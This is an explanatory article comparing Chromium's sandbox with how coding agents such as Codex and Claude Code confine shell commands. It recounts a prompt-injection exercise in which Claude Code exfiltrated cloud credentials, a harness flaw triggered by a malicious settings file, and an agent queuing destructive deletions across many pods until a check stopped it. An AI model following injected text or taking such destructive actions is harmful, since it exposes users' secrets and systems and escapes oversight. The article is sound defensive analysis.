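# Browser sandboxes as the model for confining coding agents

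## What do a web page and a coding agent's command have in common?

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a running program and on everything that program starts. Web browsers are the best-known users of sandboxes. Google launched Chrome in 2008 with a sandbox around the code that displays web pages, and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, still maintains it. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code now rely on many of the same operating-system features. A coding agent is software that lets a language model read and edit a programming project's files and choose commands for a shell (the program that turns typed commands into running programs). Those commands often run on the developer's own computer.

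### What a running program may do

An operating system runs each program as a process, with its own memory that other processes cannot normally access. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the disk, the network, the screen and the keyboard. A process can calculate by itself, but to reach anything outside its own memory it has to make a system call, a request to the kernel. Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ* explains that on Windows, code cannot perform any input or output without a system call, and most system calls involve a security check. Chromium's sandbox makes those checks fail.

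Without a sandbox they mostly succeed. Suppose a developer downloads and runs a small script that counts the lines of code in a project. The developer, like many others, keeps SSH keys in a folder named .ssh. These are secret files that open a connection to a server without a password. The script makes a system call to open one of them by name. The kernel checks which user the process belongs to, finds that this user may read the file, and returns a small number that stands for the open file. The script can then use this number, called a file descriptor on Linux and macOS, to read the key. The Windows counterpart is a handle.

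The script didn't need an SSH key to count lines, and the developer never gave it one. It could read the developer's key only because it ran as the developer. Under this kind of access, called ambient authority, a process only has to name a resource, and the kernel decides whether to allow access based on the user's identity. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008), the post that announced the Chrome sandbox, compares the Windows version of this identity to an ID card. Every process carries one, and Windows checks it against a file's list of permitted users.

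The kernel generally makes this check when a process opens a file, and afterwards the descriptor or handle serves as the permission. A trusted process can therefore open something and pass the handle to a process that could not have opened it itself. Chromium's renderers on Windows get almost everything they use this way, according to *Sandbox*, the design document for Chromium's Windows sandbox. However, an attacker can also use any handle that somebody forgot to close before the limits took effect.

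Processes can also exchange data through inter-process communication, such as a pipe (a channel that carries bytes from one process to another) or shared memory. A process with almost no rights can still do useful work if a more trusted process at the other end of the pipe acts on its behalf, which is the basis of the browser design.

### Code that the user did not write

Early web pages were documents. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes how sites then grew into active programs and the browser became something like an operating system for them. Opening a news article now usually means downloading JavaScript and running it before the reader can judge who wrote it. In 2024, 92% of pages loaded at least one resource, such as a script, image or font, from a third party rather than the site in the address bar, according to HTTP Archive's *Third Parties*, part of a regular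 survey of the web.

JavaScript on a web page has no command for opening the .ssh folder. The danger comes from bugs in the browser engine. An engine is a very large program, much of it written in C++, where a small memory error can let a malicious page run machine instructions of the attacker's choosing with all the rights of the process it has taken over. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows a piece of code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Almost everything a browser does involves handling untrustworthy input, so an engine written in C++ has to give up high privilege.

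Chromium accordingly divides the browser into separate processes. *Multi-process Architecture* distinguishes the browser process, which runs the user interface and manages the other processes, from the renderer processes, or renderers, which handle web content. The renderers parse the pages and run the scripts, and they do so inside the sandbox.

Coding agents also run unfamiliar code, but they do so because the user has delegated the choice of commands. A program called the harness runs these commands on the developer's machine and connects the user to a model that typically runs in a data centre. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks for an architecture diagram to be added to a project's README file. The harness sends this request to the model along with a list of available tools, one of which runs shell commands. The model replies with a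 request to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. The harness runs it, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another command. A one-sentence request could set off hundreds of tool calls.

Wiesen points out in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex itself runs with the real user's permissions by default. Unless something restricts it, each command the model picks has the same ambient authority as the line-counting script, including access to the user's SSH keys. Installing a package or running a project's tests can also execute programs that neither the user nor the model has read.

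Text can also be dangerous, because a model receives its instructions and its working material as one long prompt, so a sentence in a README can work as an instruction. Prompt injection is planting text in material a model reads to get the model to follow an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step was to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had entered the attacker's text, defences that compare the model's actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network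 traffic would have stopped the theft.

A coding agent can issue a damaging command without an attacker being involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check stopped Claude during a long session inside the company. Claude had tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

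With both a web page and a coding agent's command, a process on the user's machine, running under the user's name, carries out instructions that the user did not write and will mostly never see. The author of a hostile page needs a browser bug before the page can make system calls of its own choosing, and the sandbox is there in case that happens. A shell command can make such calls as soon as it starts, without any bug. If the sandbox were removed, JavaScript's own restrictions would still apply in a renderer, but a shell command would be limited only by the harness's permission check and the model's own training.

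### Two policies

According to its design document, Chromium's sandbox is meant to run code that "cannot make persistent changes to the computer or access information that is confidential". A sandboxed process can freely use only processor time and memory. Chromium's examples of what it cannot do are writing to disk and opening a window.

Codex's default is much looser. Commands can read files almost anywhere and write within the workspace (the project directory in which the user started Codex), but they can't use the internet unless the user allows it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the writable area also includes temporary directories such as /tmp, while a few folders inside the project stay read-only, including .git, which holds the project's version history, and .codex, which can hold the agent's own settings. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a similar pattern for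 Claude Code's sandbox, which the user has to switch on, except that commands can reach approved internet domains through a proxy.

| | Chromium renderer | Codex command, default mode | Claude Code command, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Only what a trusted process supplies | Almost anywhere | Whole computer, minus denied directories |
| Writing files | None | Workspace and temporary directories | Working directory and its subdirectories |
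| Network | Only through other browser processes | Off | Approved domains, through a proxy |
| Starting other programs | No | Yes, under the same limits | Yes, under the same limits |

Half of Chromium's aim, preventing persistent changes, can't apply to a coding agent. A renderer mostly produces a picture of a web page, which nobody needs to keep. Bolin observes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. The user asked for those changes to persist, so a sandbox can at most confine them to one place.

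Agent makers had some choice about the other half, confidentiality. Their defaults let a command read almost anywhere, including SSH keys in the .ssh folder, and protect those keys by giving the command no way to send them to a stranger. Anthropic warns that file and network isolation depend on each other. Without network isolation, a hijacked agent could send out SSH keys, and without file isolation, it could tamper with the system to regain network access. With an open network connection, a command under the default policy could leak a key, whereas Chromium's renderer could not because it never had the key.

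A coding agent can also leak secrets even when its commands have no network access. The harness sends whatever a command prints to the model, so if the model runs elsewhere, a key in the output leaves the user's machine, though it goes only to a company the user chose to deal with. Users can prevent this by blocking commands from reading the key, but someone has to think of doing so. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that can deny access to ~/.ssh and similar places, and Claude Code has a comparable setting.

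### Why approval prompts were not enough

Claude Code launched with a simpler rule than these policies. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the prompts, and that the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. This problem, usually called approval fatigue, appeared within weeks. Before OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows, Codex users there had even worse options. Wiesen says they could either approve nearly every command, including reads, or switch to a mode with no restrictions.

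Most commands in a day's programming are harmless and should be approved, so a 93% approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Later evidence is stronger. In August 2026 Anthropic put the approval rate at 97% and noted that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they evidently could say no when the question seemed worth reading. The company also had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on a live database, but that does not easily explain the decline over a session.

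Many users were avoiding the permission prompts anyway. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve some shell commands automatically, and most of those rules covered programs such as Python that can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

A sandbox makes most permission prompts unnecessary. If the operating system will block any write outside the project, the harness can run a command without asking and interrupt the user only when the command needs to cross that boundary. Anthropic measured 84% fewer permission prompts after adding a sandbox to Claude Code. That figure doesn't directly measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, but it does mean that the remaining prompts are more often about something that matters. OpenAI's *Sandbox* also cites fewer prompts as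 a reason for Codex's design, and adds that users no longer have to rely on the agent's intentions alone, because the limits hold regardless.

Anthropic has since added a second remedy, an automated reviewer that judges each action in the user's place, and in August 2026 began making it the default on most Claude Code plans. In the study with the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The reviewer has to recognise a dangerous command to block it. In a sandbox, the kernel blocks a forbidden write without judging the command, whether it came from an attacker, a model's mistake or a typing error.

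That indifference to motive made the browser's approach attractive, but Chromium's developers built their sandbox around the renderer, a program they could rewrite until it needed almost nothing from the operating system. They advise other programmers to sandbox only code they fully control or fully understand, since outside code may need temporary files or other things nobody foresaw, and may change with the next update. A coding agent runs mostly outside code. Wiesen lists shells, Git, Python, package managers, build tools and whatever other programs the agent decides it needs, and rejected a ready-made Windows sandbox because it suits applications whose needs are known in advance. It is therefore unclear how far a design made for renderers fits a shell.

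## How is work divided between a trusted broker and a confined process?

In Chromium, the broker is the trusted process that acts on a renderer's behalf, and the target is the confined process. Programmers had split software this way before Chrome existed. Chromium's designers compared their architecture to that of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, which uses a simpler version of this split.

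### One program in two processes

The OpenSSH server reads data from anyone who connects over the internet. It also needs the powers of the superuser, the Unix account that can do almost anything on a machine, to use the server's private key and open a terminal for each user who logs in. When a single process did all of this, a bug in the code that read network data could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

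Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the work between two processes. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged child. The child makes an empty directory the root of its file system, so it has no files to open, and then takes on an otherwise unused user identity. All network data goes to the child. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks the request before acting on it.

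The security of this split depends largely on what the child can ask the monitor for. At the start of a connection, an OpenSSH server has to prove its identity by signing data with its private key. If the child could request the key, an attacker who had taken over the child could steal it, so the child instead sends the data to the monitor and gets back a signature. Sometimes the child needs access to a resource as well as information. A logged-in user needs a terminal, which only the superuser can create, so the monitor creates one and passes the open file descriptor to the child.

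The monitor also tracks how far a login has progressed. At first it accepts only requests for the numbers used in the key exchange and for the signature. After the key exchange it accepts only a user name lookup, and password checks come later. If the child requests anything out of order, the monitor shuts down. Provos and colleagues argue that a sandbox imposed from outside could not follow these stages, because the operating system has no information about whether anyone has logged in. The monitor can be this strict because the same programmers control both halves. A child that works properly never makes a request out of order, so such a request points to a bug or an attack.

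After OpenSSH was split, about two thirds of its code, including libraries, ran without privileges. Provos and colleagues therefore estimated that two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra rights, but this assumes that bugs are spread evenly across the code. Their review of known flaws is better evidence. The split contained all five flaws they describe, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. Splitting the program required changing about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000, and it made no significant difference to login times.

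Once the user has logged in, OpenSSH's monitor starts a new child process with all of that user's rights, because the user wants a shell. An attacker who takes over this child still can't become the superuser but can do anything to the user's own files. A coding agent starts work at about the point where OpenSSH stops protecting those files.

### How Chromium divided the browser

*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes how Chrome's first releases divided work between a trusted browser process, which acted for the user, and a confined renderer, which acted for the web. The renderer handled jobs with a history of security bugs, such as parsing HTML, decoding images and running JavaScript. The browser process managed cookies, saved passwords, windows and network connections.

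To show a website's small icon, for example, the browser process downloads the image file but doesn't decode it. It sends the file to a renderer, gets back a plain grid of pixels and copies that to the screen. This keeps a malformed image from reaching a decoder in the process that has the user's rights. Network code, however, parsed and decompressed some data in the browser process, because moving that work would have made the browser slower and the code more complicated.

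To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took the 129 vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008 and worked out where each would have been in Chromium. They placed 87 in the renderer. The sandbox was mainly meant for flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code. Of the 54 such flaws, 38 (70%) fell in the renderer, where the sandbox would have limited the damage. Another 11 fell in the browser process, and the remaining 5, all from Internet Explorer, fitted neither.

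The 70% is a rough estimate of how much of the danger lay in code that Chromium had moved into the sandbox. People then working for Google projected it from other companies' browsers. Their count doesn't measure how often attackers could break out of the sandbox itself. Browser makers also counted bugs differently, and one Firefox entry could cover twenty or thirty bugs.

The 11 flaws in the browser process are just as relevant to a coding agent. Eight came from passing an input to the operating system without checking it properly, rather than from memory errors. In one case, the browser was asking Windows to open another program. More sandboxing would probably not have helped, because some process eventually had to make the system call. Even when dangerous work is moved out of the confined process, the broker still has to recognise harmful requests.

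### A request, step by step

In Chromium's Windows design, the browser process acts as the broker and sets a policy before it starts a renderer. The policy includes a general level of restriction, usually the strictest available. The broker can then add exceptions for particular files, registry entries or other resources. One example rule lets a confined process read files in a certain log folder if their names start with "d" and end in ".dmp".

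The browser process then starts the target without its full restrictions. Windows first has to load libraries and set up the program, which involves many undocumented resources that can change at any time. The target's first thread therefore briefly gets a more powerful identity. When the target is ready, it calls LowerToken, a function that permanently discards that identity.

From then on, the target can open almost nothing on its own. Chromium can patch certain Windows functions inside the target so that a call to open a file becomes a message to the broker. The broker checks the call against its rules and either refuses it or makes the call itself, sometimes with different parameters. If the call succeeds, the target receives the result, such as a handle to the open file, and the code that made the call can continue as though it had opened the file itself.

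Chromium's document states that the patches provide no security. They sit in the target's own memory, where an attacker who has taken over the process can avoid them and make a system call directly. The kernel stops the attacker by checking the target's weakened identity and refusing access. The patches are there for compatibility. Some code inside the sandbox comes from libraries that Chromium's developers can't rewrite, and it would fail if its ordinary calls to Windows stopped working. The target also checks the rules before it sends a message, but only to save time, and the broker checks them again.

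The broker sets these rules before a target starts, when no web page has had a chance to influence them. It can't change them while the target is running, though it can give the next target different ones. Chromium assumes a target is hostile from about the moment it accepts outside input, so if the broker could add rules after that point, an attacker inside the target could influence them.

### Uploading one file

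A renderer can gain access to something new even when the rules are fixed. Suppose a user wants to attach a photograph to a webmail message. When the user clicks the upload button, the browser process, not the renderer, opens the file picker. The user picks beach.jpg, and the browser process records that this renderer may upload that file.

When the page sends the message, the renderer asks the browser process to upload the photograph. The browser process finds the photograph on its list of files the user picked, reads it and sends it over the network. The renderer never opens the file itself. If a hostile page took over the renderer and asked for the user's SSH key, the browser process would refuse, because the user never picked that file.

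Barth and colleagues treat the user's choice of a file as permission to upload it. The user has to pick a file anyway, so this needs no extra dialog and avoids the approval fatigue described in the previous section. The permission covers only that file, but in the 2008 design it lasted until the renderer closed, and a hijacked renderer could send the file to any website.

### The harness as a broker

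In a coding agent, the harness does most of the broker's work. It chooses the limits, starts each command inside them and handles requests for exceptions. (On Windows, Codex spreads this work over separate programs, which the next section describes.)

| Job | Chromium's browser process | A coding agent's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limits | Before each renderer starts | From defaults and settings that can change during a session |
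| Starting the confined process | A renderer | A shell command, which can start other programs |
| Receiving requests | From the renderer | From the model, typically in a data centre |
| Checking requests | Against rules and the user's own choices | Against permission rules, or by asking the user or an automated reviewer |
| Granting an exception | Usually one resource, such as a file | Often a whole command outside the sandbox |

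The resemblance is closest when the model uses the harness's own file tools. When Claude edits a file with Claude Code's Edit tool, it names a path, and the harness checks that path against its permission rules before making the change. According to Anthropic's documentation, these tools rely on the permission system and don't run in the sandbox. As with Chromium's browser process, confinement then depends on that check. Anthropic found a weakness in this kind of check in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. A symbolic link (a file that points to another location) inside an approved folder could lead to a place the user had not approved, so the harness has to follow the link before it checks the path.

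Shell commands are harder for a broker to serve. Chromium's sandbox is a library linked into both the broker and the target, so a renderer can send requests to the broker. Git, npm and Python don't contain such a library. If the sandbox stops one of them from opening a file, the program usually prints an error and quits.

The harness passes that error to the model, which can request to rerun the whole command outside the sandbox. For example, `npm install`, which downloads packages for a JavaScript project, fails under Codex's default policy because commands can't use the network. If the user approves the model's request, npm starts again with the user's full rights. It needed a connection to only one package registry, but now npm and any scripts that come with the packages can send the user's SSH keys to anyone.

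Claude Code has a similar route out of the sandbox. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may retry it with a parameter named `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`, subject to the usual permission check. Users can turn off this option. They can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests listing Docker, a tool for running programs in containers, because it doesn't work inside the sandbox. Chromium had the same problem in 2008 with plug-ins such as Flash, whose makers expected full access to the computer. By default, Chromium also ran plug-ins outside the sandbox, so a bug in one could still let an attacker install malware.

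Connections to a particular website can get a narrower exception because many programs already support network proxies. Claude Code's proxy can prompt the user about a new domain while the command stays in the sandbox. A later section covers these network brokers.

### Asking before each program starts

OpenAI has tried using a broker with ordinary programs. Socket's *@openai/codex-shell-tool-mcp* describes an experimental OpenAI package with a modified version of Bash, a common shell. Before starting any program, this Bash queries a server outside the sandbox for instructions.

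This solves a problem with checking commands as text. If a model outputs the command `ls`, which normally lists files, the harness can't be sure which program will start, because the shell may define `ls` as something else or find a different program with that name first. By the time Bash is about to start the program, its full path is known. The server compares that path with the user's rules and can forbid the program, ask the user, or let it run outside the sandbox. Programs that match no rule run inside the sandbox.

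The method resembles Chromium's patched Windows functions, and the kernel's limits still apply to a program that gets around it. But it allows much larger exceptions. In OpenSSH, the monitor opens one terminal and passes its descriptor to the confined child. *codex-shell-escalation* explains that when OpenAI's server takes over a program, the confined process sends its open descriptors to the server, so that the program can run outside the sandbox with the same input and output. The user's rules can single out a program by its exact path, but the sandbox no longer limits which files the program opens once it runs outside.

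### Limits that change during a session

Users can also loosen a coding agent's limits while it is working. A Codex user can switch to full access mid-session with the `/permissions` command, according to OpenAI. When Claude Code blocks a network request, the user can allow it once or change the settings to always allow it. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required package is missing, the harness shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has set it to fail instead.

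This flexibility is useful because a developer may not know at the start of a task that the tests need a database or that the build writes to a second folder. OpenSSH also changes what it permits as a login proceeds, but its programmers wrote out every stage in advance. In a coding agent, the user or the model decides what to permit during the work, often after the model has read files and web pages that could contain an attacker's text.

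Permanent exceptions to the sandbox are the most dangerous. Codex users can write rules that let all commands with a given prefix run outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had written such a rule for all commands starting with `python`, which removes most of the sandbox's protection. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals.

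### Requests from a model

The browser process can handle requests from a renderer that an attacker may control, as long as each request is narrow. When a renderer requests a file, the browser process can check whether the user picked it, and the reason for the request doesn't matter. A request to run a script outside the sandbox is harder for a coding agent's harness to check, because the script's effects depend on its contents and on everything it starts. The harness often has to ask someone to judge the command's purpose.

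That somebody can be the user or, in Codex's Auto-review mode, a second model. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and asked to go outside it for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of those requests and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

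The 99% approval rate probably reflects mostly ordinary requests, such as a network call or a small Python script, rather than attacks. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.3% of cases in which the agent went too far on its own. Human and automated testers still found ways to mislead it, and OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees. A mistaken approval is also more serious here than one for a single file, because it lets a command run entirely outside the sandbox.

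OpenSSH's monitor shuts down at the first bad request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that Codex instead tells the model why the reviewer refused and instructs it not to reach the same result by a workaround. Codex interrupts the model's turn only after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. The harness can't treat a refused request as good evidence of an attack, because even a well-behaved model often runs into limits, unlike a well-behaved renderer, which has no reason to ask for things it can't have.

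If the reviewer is too strict, the user can approve one recently refused action for a single retry. The approval doesn't cover similar actions, and the reviewer still checks the retry. The approval is narrower than a rule allowing all Python commands but broader than picking one file, because the approved command may do many things.

The harness can also be attacked before the model makes any request. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in how Claude Code started up. In the most direct case, an attacker put a settings file into a project that set a command to run automatically, and Claude Code ran it before asking the user whether to trust the folder. The harness read the attacker's input with the user's full rights, without involving the confined process. Chromium tries to avoid this kind of exposure by sending even small icons to a renderer. Claude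 Code now waits for the user's answer before reading such settings.

### Inside or outside the sandbox

The agent loop, the part of the harness that sends text to the model and acts on its replies, can itself run inside the sandbox. Many local agents don't run it there. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agents' source code, describes agents such as OpenClaw in which every stage runs with the user's full rights and no internal boundary would contain a fault.

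Claude Code keeps its agent loop outside the sandbox and puts only shell commands inside. The outer process decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic acknowledges that an injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

In the first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic instead put both the loop and the commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and file system. The user's chosen folder and a settings folder were the only parts of the real computer visible inside it. Many Cowork users can't read shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. No process outside the virtual machine was allowed to grant a command an exception.

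While the loop ran inside the virtual machine, it couldn't start if the virtual machine failed to start, so Claude couldn't help the user find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic therefore moved the loop out and left code execution inside. It judged that this had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the code can reach.

That is a good argument about the commands, but it doesn't cover the loop. A bug in the loop could once damage only the virtual machine, but now it can affect the user's computer. Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which connect Claude to other programs, out of the virtual machine. Some of them had to reach databases and other processes on the user's computer. Users and administrators now have to trust these servers as they would any other software they install.

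Moving the loop out can also make a system safer. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that at first kept the loop, the credentials and Claude's code in one container. An attacker who got Claude to read its environment could steal the credentials and use them to start new sessions without the original limits. Anthropic moved the loop out of the container and made the credentials unreachable from the sandbox where Claude's code runs. When Claude needs an outside tool, a proxy fetches the right credential from a separate store and makes the call. The sandbox receives only the result, much as OpenSSH's child process receives a signature without seeing the key.

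The change also let a session continue after its container failed, and sessions that didn't need a container no longer had to wait for one to start. The median wait for the model's first output fell by about 60%.

A harness can also confine itself. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a Linux sandbox that can wrap each command. It can also let a harness give up some of its own file and network rights after it has started, much as a renderer does with LowerToken. A harness that confines itself this way can use only Sandlock's fixed limits, because the part of Sandlock that makes decisions while a program runs needs a separate parent process.

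NVIDIA's OpenShell, announced in March 2026, runs the whole agent, including an unmodified harness such as Claude Code or Codex, inside a sandbox and enforces the policy from a separate process outside it. NVIDIA calls this "the browser tab model applied to agents". The comparison fits in that a hijacked harness can't lift its own limits. Unlike a renderer, though, the agent can propose a policy change when it hits a limit, and if the developer approves, the change takes effect while the agent is running. The final decision therefore rests with a person who may have already approved many such requests.

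## How do restricted tokens confine a renderer and an agent's command on Windows?

Chromium and Codex both use the Windows function CreateRestrictedToken. Chromium uses it to start a process that can open almost nothing, while Codex uses it to start commands that can read most of the disk but write to only a few folders. The results differ because the two programs pass the function different identities, and Codex also sets an optional flag.

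### How Windows decides whether to open a file

Windows gives every process an access token that serves as its identity. The token contains a security identifier (SID) for the user, one for each of the user's groups and one for the current login session. It also lists privileges, which are general powers such as shutting down the computer.

Each entry in a file's access control list allows or denies certain rights to one user, group or login session, as Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works* explains. Windows compares the entries with the token in order. It refuses access as soon as an entry denies a requested right, and grants access once the entries have allowed every requested right. If it reaches the end of the list before that, it refuses. According to Microsoft's *Access control lists*, Windows gives everyone access to a file that has no list, but refuses everyone if the list exists and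 is empty.

CreateRestrictedToken makes a weaker copy of an existing token. Microsoft's *CreateRestrictedToken function (securitybaseapi.h)* describes three ways to weaken it:

- The function can remove privileges.
- It can mark a SID as deny-only. Windows then still obeys entries that deny access to that SID but ignores entries that allow it.
- It can add a list of restricting SIDs. Windows then checks access twice, once with the token's ordinary SIDs and once with the restricting SIDs, and both checks have to succeed.

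The optional flag, WRITE_RESTRICTED, applies the second check only to writes.

### The renderer's token

Chromium's sandbox has several token levels, and renderers get the strictest. Chromium lists what that token contains:

| Part of the token | Contents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SIDs | The login session's SID, with the user and all groups marked deny-only |
| Restricting SIDs | Only the null SID, which stands for nobody |
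| Privileges | None |
| Integrity level | Untrusted, the lowest |

A renderer can open a file only if the file's access control list grants access to both the login session and the null SID. Chromium's developers consider it nearly impossible to find an existing resource that does. A looser level in Chromium's source code keeps the Users and Everyone groups active in both checks, so a process at that level could still open any file that ordinary users may read. The looser restricted levels also let a process reach a file through a folder it can't open, a privilege that the strictest level removes.

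A restricted token doesn't block access to resources that have no access control list for Windows to check. Drives formatted as FAT or FAT32, common on USB sticks, don't store these lists, so an attacker who has taken over a renderer could read and write files on them after guessing their paths.

### Limits beyond the token

Chromium places each renderer in a job object, a Windows feature that sets limits on a group of processes. The renderer's job allows only one active process, so the renderer can't start another program. The job also blocks the clipboard and changes to display settings. Attackers can sometimes break out of a job's limits, so Chromium also sets a separate Windows option that forbids child processes. These restrictions don't hinder a renderer, which has no reason to start programs, but a shell under the same process limit couldn't run Git.

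A third mechanism is a separate desktop. A desktop here is a Windows object that groups programs' windows. Programs on the same desktop can send each other window messages without access checks, so a restricted process could attack an unrestricted program by sending it messages. Chromium therefore puts its confined processes on their own invisible desktop, which uses about 4 MB of memory. Codex's sandbox also uses a private desktop by default, according to OpenAI's *Windows*.

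The fourth mechanism is the integrity level. Windows ranks processes and files as untrusted, low, medium, high or system, and by default a process can read something ranked above it but not write to it. Most desktop programs run at medium, while renderers run at untrusted. Chromium calls this level somewhat redundant, since the other three mechanisms already block everything it would, but keeps it as an extra defence.

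Chromium later added a limit on network access. It gives the renderer's token the attributes of an AppContainer, Windows' built-in sandbox for apps. An app in an AppContainer starts with very little access and gains more through named capabilities, including one for internet access. Chromium grants the renderer none of them, so Windows refuses its network connections. This doesn't require administrator rights, whereas Codex's network block does.

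These access checks don't help if a system call can trigger a bug in the kernel itself. According to Chromium, Windows has no practical way to block all system calls from sandboxed code. But Chromium can block the calls handled by win32k.sys, the part of the kernel that manages windows and graphics, which significantly reduces the kernel's attack surface.

Even this block works only if the confined program has been prepared for it. According to Chromium's list of sandbox settings, programs linked to two common Windows libraries make win32k calls as they start, even if they never use win32k again. Chromium has to fake that part of the start-up. A coding agent can't prepare every compiler and script interpreter in the same way.

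### Starting a program that can't open its own libraries

Windows couldn't load a program's libraries with the renderer's strict token alone, so a renderer starts with a more powerful identity and discards it by calling LowerToken(), as the previous section described. The process has the strict token from the beginning, but its first thread impersonates a second token with an identity close to the user's own, and Windows checks that thread's token instead of the process's. Any other thread has only the strict token. Chromium's developers can therefore have the renderer do one-time privileged work at start-up without writing a rule to permit it.

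This is safe only if the program discards the powerful token itself. Chromium's renderer is written to do this, but if a harness started Git the same way, Git would keep the powerful token. Codex instead starts each command with the token it will keep. This works because a program mostly needs to read files to start, and Codex allows most reads.

### Why OpenAI rejected the ready-made options

Wiesen considered three existing Windows features before OpenAI built its own sandbox. AppContainer was attractive because the operating system enforces it, but it suits apps whose needs are known in advance. By default, an AppContainer process can open only files whose access control lists grant access to application packages. This doesn't matter to a renderer, which gets its files from the browser process, but a coding agent may need a compiler in one folder, a Python installation in another and a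 test tool it has just installed.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop. It can run almost any program and gives stronger isolation than AppContainer. However, Codex has to work on the user's own project with their own tools, and a separate virtual machine would have to be set up and connected to the user's real one. Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

The last option was to run commands at low integrity and relabel the workspace as low, so that commands could write there and nowhere else. This wouldn't have needed administrator rights. But other low-integrity processes could also write to the project if the project's access list allowed it. Such processes run at low integrity partly because they are less trusted. Chromium's graphics process is one example.

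Google made the opposite choice for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes a Windows sandbox that marks files and folders as low integrity when it needs to write to them. The labels remain after the session ends, but users can reset them by hand. OpenAI's method also leaves permanent changes on the user's files, but they apply only to an identity that Codex created for its sandbox.

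### A token that restricts only writes

Codex's first Windows sandbox, released in alpha in October 2025, needed no administrator rights. During setup, Codex created a synthetic SID called `sandbox-write`, an identifier that belonged to no real user or group. Codex then let this SID write and delete files in the workspace, and in any other folder the user had made writable, by adding entries to those folders' access control lists. Other entries denied the SID write access to the .git, .codex and .agents folders inside the workspace.

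Codex then starts each command with a write-restricted copy of the user's token. The restricting SIDs are `sandbox-write`, the login session and Everyone (the group that includes all users). Windows checks only the user's ordinary identity when a command reads a file, but for writes it also checks for an entry that allows one of the three restricting SIDs.

Including Everyone left a gap because some folders on a Windows computer allow anyone to write to them. A command could pass both checks there with or without an entry for `sandbox-write`, even when the user had put Codex in read-only mode. OpenAI's record of code changes shows that its developers first added a warning about these folders and then, in November 2025, entries that deny Codex's SIDs access to them. Codex has to find the folders first, and an earlier change had limited the search to two seconds and made it skip some locations.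 OpenAI still tells users in its documentation that Codex may warn them about folders it can't fully protect.

Codex used to store the synthetic SID's value in a file inside the workspace, where a sandboxed command could overwrite it and weaken the sandbox. The developers moved the file to Codex's own settings folder. Until February 2026, one SID also covered every workspace, so a command working on one project could write to another project that Codex had set up. Each workspace now has its own SID.

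Chromium avoids these problems because its browser process opens files for a renderer and passes it the handles, which disappear when the renderer closes. Codex adds permission entries to the user's real files, and those entries remain after the command ends. Adding them can be slow in a large project, and Wiesen found that changing the policy later took a lot of work. He still considered this acceptable, because a sandbox flexible enough for an agent's work has to change something about the real file system.

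### From advisory network limits to a firewall

The write-restricted token didn't limit network access. Codex couldn't install Windows Firewall rules without administrator rights, so the first version relied on environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from the program that started it. Codex set the network proxy variables to an address on the user's computer where nothing was listening, so a Git command that used HTTPS would try to connect through that address and fail. Codex also made Git's SSH connections fail immediately, and it put dummy versions of two SSH programs where the shell would find them before the real ones.

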